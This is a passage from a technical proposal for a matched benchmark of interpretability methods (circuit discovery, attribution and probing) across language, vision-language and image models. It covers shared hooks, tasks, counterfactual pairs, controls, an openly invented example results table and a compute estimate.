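Using a different toolkit for each kind of model would make it impossible to separate the effect of the toolkit from that of the input, because default settings differ in ways that affect results. By default, CircuitKIT places MLP "neurons" at the block's output, the choice that gave Arora and colleagues circuits about 100 times larger. In Sheta and colleagues' probing example, the probe uses an average over all input tokens, which can hide information present in only a few image patches.

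Memory limits can change the input a model receives. Ky and colleagues capped InternVL at two image tiles and limited Qwen2.5-VL's resolution so that the gradient methods would fit in memory. A benchmark should apply any such cap to every method and record it.

The safest approach is to use one set of hooks for every model. Before comparing methods, the team should run a text task through both these hooks and an established toolkit, and check that the logits and patching effects match. They will probably have to write some model interfaces themselves, because existing toolkits may not support newer models. The VLM-Lens paper lists Qwen2-VL, while *iLens* (2026), a study of how to decode activations, covers Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4.

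### A minimal matched suite

- **Models.** Use three families, each in the four setups proposed earlier (language model, VLM given text, VLM given images, and image encoder with a classification head). Qwen3 8B with Qwen3-VL 8B could form one family, and Mistral Nemo with Pixtral another. Newer families may lack a separate text-only model, since *iLens* uses the same Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models for both text and images.
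- **Tasks.** Use counting, naming a colour, and judging left or right. A small head on an image encoder can answer all three. Keep a task only if accuracy is at least 75% in every setup.
- **Pairs.** Write 500 counterfactual pairs per task, each in a text and an image version, with 200 for discovery and training, 100 for tuning and 200 for the private test. CircuitKIT's automatic check could screen the text pairs for matching length, one-token answers and a clear logit difference. The image pairs also need the checks for edited images described earlier.
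- **Methods.** Run eight circuit methods, eight input attribution methods and four probes, and rank each group separately. With eight methods, a tau of 0.64 is enough for a p-value below 0.05. Four probes can't reach that level, so the suite can only describe how they rank.
- **Controls.** Score random circuits and random attributions, and train the same probes on untrained copies of the networks.

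Each row of the results table should cover one method in one setup. These rows are again invented.

| Method | Setup | Random | Ceiling and its source | Score | Normalised | Overlap across resamples | Settings tried | GPU hours | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Language model | 0.30 | 1.00, known maximum | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 10 | 2 | Run |
| A | Image encoder | 0.45 | 0.65, best so far | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 10 | 1 | Run |
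| C | VLM, images | 0.40 | 0.60, best so far | – | – | – | – | – | Not run, out of memory |

Three families with four setups and three tasks make 36 cells. If a run means one method with one group of settings on one cell, the count is:

| Part | Calculation | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | 36 cells × 8 methods × 2 corruptions × 5 resamples | 2,880 |
| Attribution | 36 cells × 8 methods × 2 replacements | 576 |
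| Probes | 36 cells × 4 probes × 5 resamples | 720 |
| Random circuits | 36 cells × 2 corruptions × 5 seeds | 360 |
| Random attributions | 36 cells × 2 replacements × 5 seeds | 360 |
| Probes on untrained networks | 36 cells × 4 probes × 5 seeds | 720 |
| Tuning, on one task per setup | 12 setups × 20 methods × 10 settings | 2,400 |
| **Total** | | **8,016** |

If these runs average ten minutes each, they would take about 1,340 GPU hours, while Ky and colleagues estimate roughly 300 for their benchmark. Five resamples are far fewer than 100, so the leading circuit methods would need more repeats on a few cells.

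Sequential search takes too much compute to be one of the eight circuit methods. On a decoder with 23,577 edges, testing every edge on 200 pairs takes 4.7 million forward passes, or about 26 hours at 50 pairs a second, for a single run. GPT-2 Small and ViT-B, the pair suggested earlier for a direct test, have far fewer edges, so comparing sequential search with the gradient methods on them would take much less compute.
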